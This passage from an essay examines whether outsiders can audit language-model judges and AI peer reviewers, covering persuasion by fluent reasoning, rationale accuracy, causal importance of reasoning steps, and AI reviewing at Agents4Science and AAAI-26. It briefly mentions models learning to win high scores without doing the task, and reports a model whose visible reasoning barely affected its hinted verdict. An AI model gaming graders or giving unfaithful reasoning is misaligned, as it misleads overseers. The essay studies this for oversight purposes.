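Reading the reasoning made the weaker models much worse at finding errors. Qwen3-8B caught half of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 14% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from catching 71% to 92%, although it also rejected 40 more right answers. Readers who can't find the mistake in an argument may judge the answer better without seeing the argument, because a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look more credible.

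Even the strong readers responded partly to style. When DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every reader became more likely to accept an answer after seeing the reasoning. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. Putting the statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. GPT-4o was therefore rejecting some answers because their explanations were clumsy, and it would likewise be more likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanation were well written.

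The strong readers didn't improve on every task. On questions that require combining several facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% when it saw the reasoning, because it became too likely to reject right answers. Tu and colleagues also had the readers give their verdicts without first reasoning through the question themselves. Doing so might help a model resist bad arguments, since it raised the accuracy of many language-model judges.

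This experiment would be easy to run with people. A journal could plant errors in a set of papers, collect reviews that miss some of them, and ask specialists which verdicts are wrong. Half of the specialists, chosen at random, would see only the paper and the verdict, and the other half would also see the review. The difference between the groups would measure how much the reasons help. The padding experiment on NeurIPS reviews, where raters preferred longer text with no added content, suggests that some of the specialists would also find a polished review too persuasive.

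### Do language-model judges name the mistake?

A language-model judge's rationale is easy to check if it points to a particular error in the losing answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested whether the rationales of seven judges did this. They built pairs of answers with an error planted in one, such as an invented fact or a reversed cause and effect. Each judge wrote a short rationale and then chose the better answer. When the choice was right, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided whether the rationale identified the planted error. General praise for the better answer didn't count.

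In a sample of 700 rationales, 100 from each judge, 622 (89%) named the planted error. On a harder set of pairs, the share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This ranking is unreliable because the harder set supplied few rationales, and the interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%. A person who rated 120 of the rationales agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings on 110. The person accepted the other ten, which the model had rejected, so 89% is probably a slight underestimate. But the person could see the model's ratings, which would tend to raise their agreement.

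Most of these rationales meet the first condition for inspection. But the test covers only correct verdicts, and to catch bad judgments, a reader needs to know what the rationales for wrong verdicts look like. If judges become vague when they are wrong, a reader could flag every rationale that names no specific error, and would wrongly flag at most about 11% of the correct verdicts. If judges instead invent a specific error in the better answer, the reader has to know enough to see that the error isn't there.

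How often a judge gives both a correct verdict and a matching reason varies much more between judges. On the harder set, GPT-4o mini's rationale named the error in 75% of the correct verdicts that Li and colleagues examined, but its verdicts were so rarely correct that it gave both in only about 20% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave both in 77%.

Omissions were the hardest errors to inspect. Li and colleagues made some answers worse by deleting a necessary qualification, such as a group of patients who shouldn't take a drug. On a hard set of answer pairs that they built without looking at the judges' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge, at 76%, but it chose correctly in only 37% of the 30 pairs with an omission. The human rater and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed least often on rationales about omissions. A reader can look up a false statement in an answer, but if both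 the answer and the rationale leave out a qualification, only a reader who already knows it will notice.

### Which steps changed the answer?

Some models publish a long chain of thought, and a reader might try to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps affect the answer. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and had it finish the problem 50 times from that point. If V is the share of these attempts that reach the model's original answer, the importance of a step is

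importance = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

They called a step consequential if it very probably changed V by more than 0.1. For example, in a geometry problem, a model wrote two sentences that look equally important. When it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, V didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, V rose from about 52% to 94%.

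Du and colleagues then asked other models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. These steps are rare, fewer than 2 in 100 for the smallest model on most of the test problems. The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about one-ninth of what a perfect judge could have, given the noise in the measurements.

Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task did better, but mainly on wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. When the final answer was right, 8% to 16% were consequential, compared with a maximum of 72%.

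This difference is encouraging for readers looking for mistakes, since the wrong answers are the ones that matter. However, it may make the trained models look better than they are. Du and colleagues point out that in wrong answers the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find and doesn't explain the mistake. The trained models also needed many examples of the same model's reasoning, which an outside reader wouldn't have. All of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and small models.

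A reader can also check whether an argument is valid without knowing which steps affected the model's answer. If the model would have reached the right answer from any point in its reasoning, this measure gives every step zero importance, although the argument may need all of them. The measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know why the model went wrong.

Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about moral conflicts, with or without a hint about who was in the wrong. The share of responses containing a step that affected the answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so in most cases the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began. A reader checking that reasoning would be checking text that had almost no effect on the verdict.

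### Two conferences with AI reviewers

In 2025 Stanford University and the company Together AI ran Agents4Science, which *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes as the first conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and their prompts included sample ICLR reviews. The organizers said they would publish all the reviews, with information on the models that wrote them. They also provide the prompts, according to the conference's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*.

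The blog post *can ai replace human paper reviewers* describes how its writer, an outsider, soon downloaded the reviews of the 315 submissions with one AI tool and analyzed them with another. In the resulting *Research Analysis*, all 751 AI reviews had the maximum confidence rating of 5 out of 5, while human reviewers averaged 3.5. The AI reviewers nevertheless agreed with each other only about half the time, and one paper received a score of 1 from one model and 6 from another. A language model did the calculations, so they need checking, which anyone can do with the public reviews.

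A reader who opened just one of these reviews would have seen a confident reviewer. The confidence scores were useless because they never varied, which a reader could notice only by comparing many reviews. Comparing reviews also identifies the papers that most need a second look. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 6, at least one of them is badly wrong, but a person would still have to read the paper and both reviews to judge which.

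The AAAI conference used AI reviews on a much larger scale, but to supplement human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation. Authors and committee members read it alongside the human reviews and gave 5,834 responses to an optional survey.

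Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest difference on identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to exaggerate minor problems. Among committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

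These readers had the paper, the expertise and a reason to read closely, so they were better placed than most outsiders to inspect the reviews. But the survey records their opinions of the reviews, and nobody checked whether the errors they noticed were real. The committee had more than 28,000 members but gave only 1,434 responses about AI reviews, so selection effects are likely here too.

### Publishing a language-model judge's record

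Outsiders need more than the rationales to check a language-model judge. The table lists what its developer would need to publish.

| Part of the record | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| The work exactly as the model received it, including names, dates and the order of the answers | Check the rationale against the work and look for irrelevant cues |
| The full prompt, with the criteria and the output format | See what the judge had to assess, and whether the reasons came before the verdict |
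| The dated model version and its settings, such as reasoning effort | Run the same judge again |
| Every rationale and verdict, including repeated runs and failed outputs | Measure how often the judge contradicts itself |
| The rule that turned verdicts into a decision, and any human changes | Find out whether the judge's verdict decided the matter |

Li and colleagues' release comes close to this. They print their full prompts, give the exact version of the model that rated the rationales, and release the results for each item. AAAI's system saved its logs and the reports from each stage for auditing, but outsiders can use the logs only if the conference releases them.

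A reader with a complete record can run cue tests on the judge instead of relying on its rationales. The AAAI system cost less than a dollar per paper, so repeating 1,000 such reviews would cost less than $1,000.

The record also lets a reader estimate the judge's error rate from a sample. Let s be the share of wrong verdicts that the reader flags and t the share of sound verdicts that the reader flags by mistake. If the reader flags a share f of the sample, the estimated share of wrong verdicts is

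w = (f − t) / (s − t)

The reader in the invented example has s = 0.60 and t = 0.10. Flagging 15 verdicts in a random sample of 100 gives w = (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true error rate. With only 100 verdicts, chance could easily put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 24%. With 1,000 verdicts, the range narrows to between about 6% and 14%. The reader first has to measure s and t on verdicts whose correctness is known. Without those measurements, the 15 flags would suggest an error rate of 15%.

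If a developer publishes a judge's prompt and model, authors can use them to rewrite their work until the judge approves it. This can go as far as winning high scores without doing the task, as some models have learned to do. A conference could avoid most of this by publishing the record after its decisions and changing the prompt for the next round. It would also need the authors' permission to publish rejected papers.

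The record also becomes less useful once a company withdraws the model version, because outsiders can no longer rerun the judge unless the model's files are public. A developer who expects this can run the cue tests in advance, for example by judging every pair in both orders, and save those outputs with the rest of the record.
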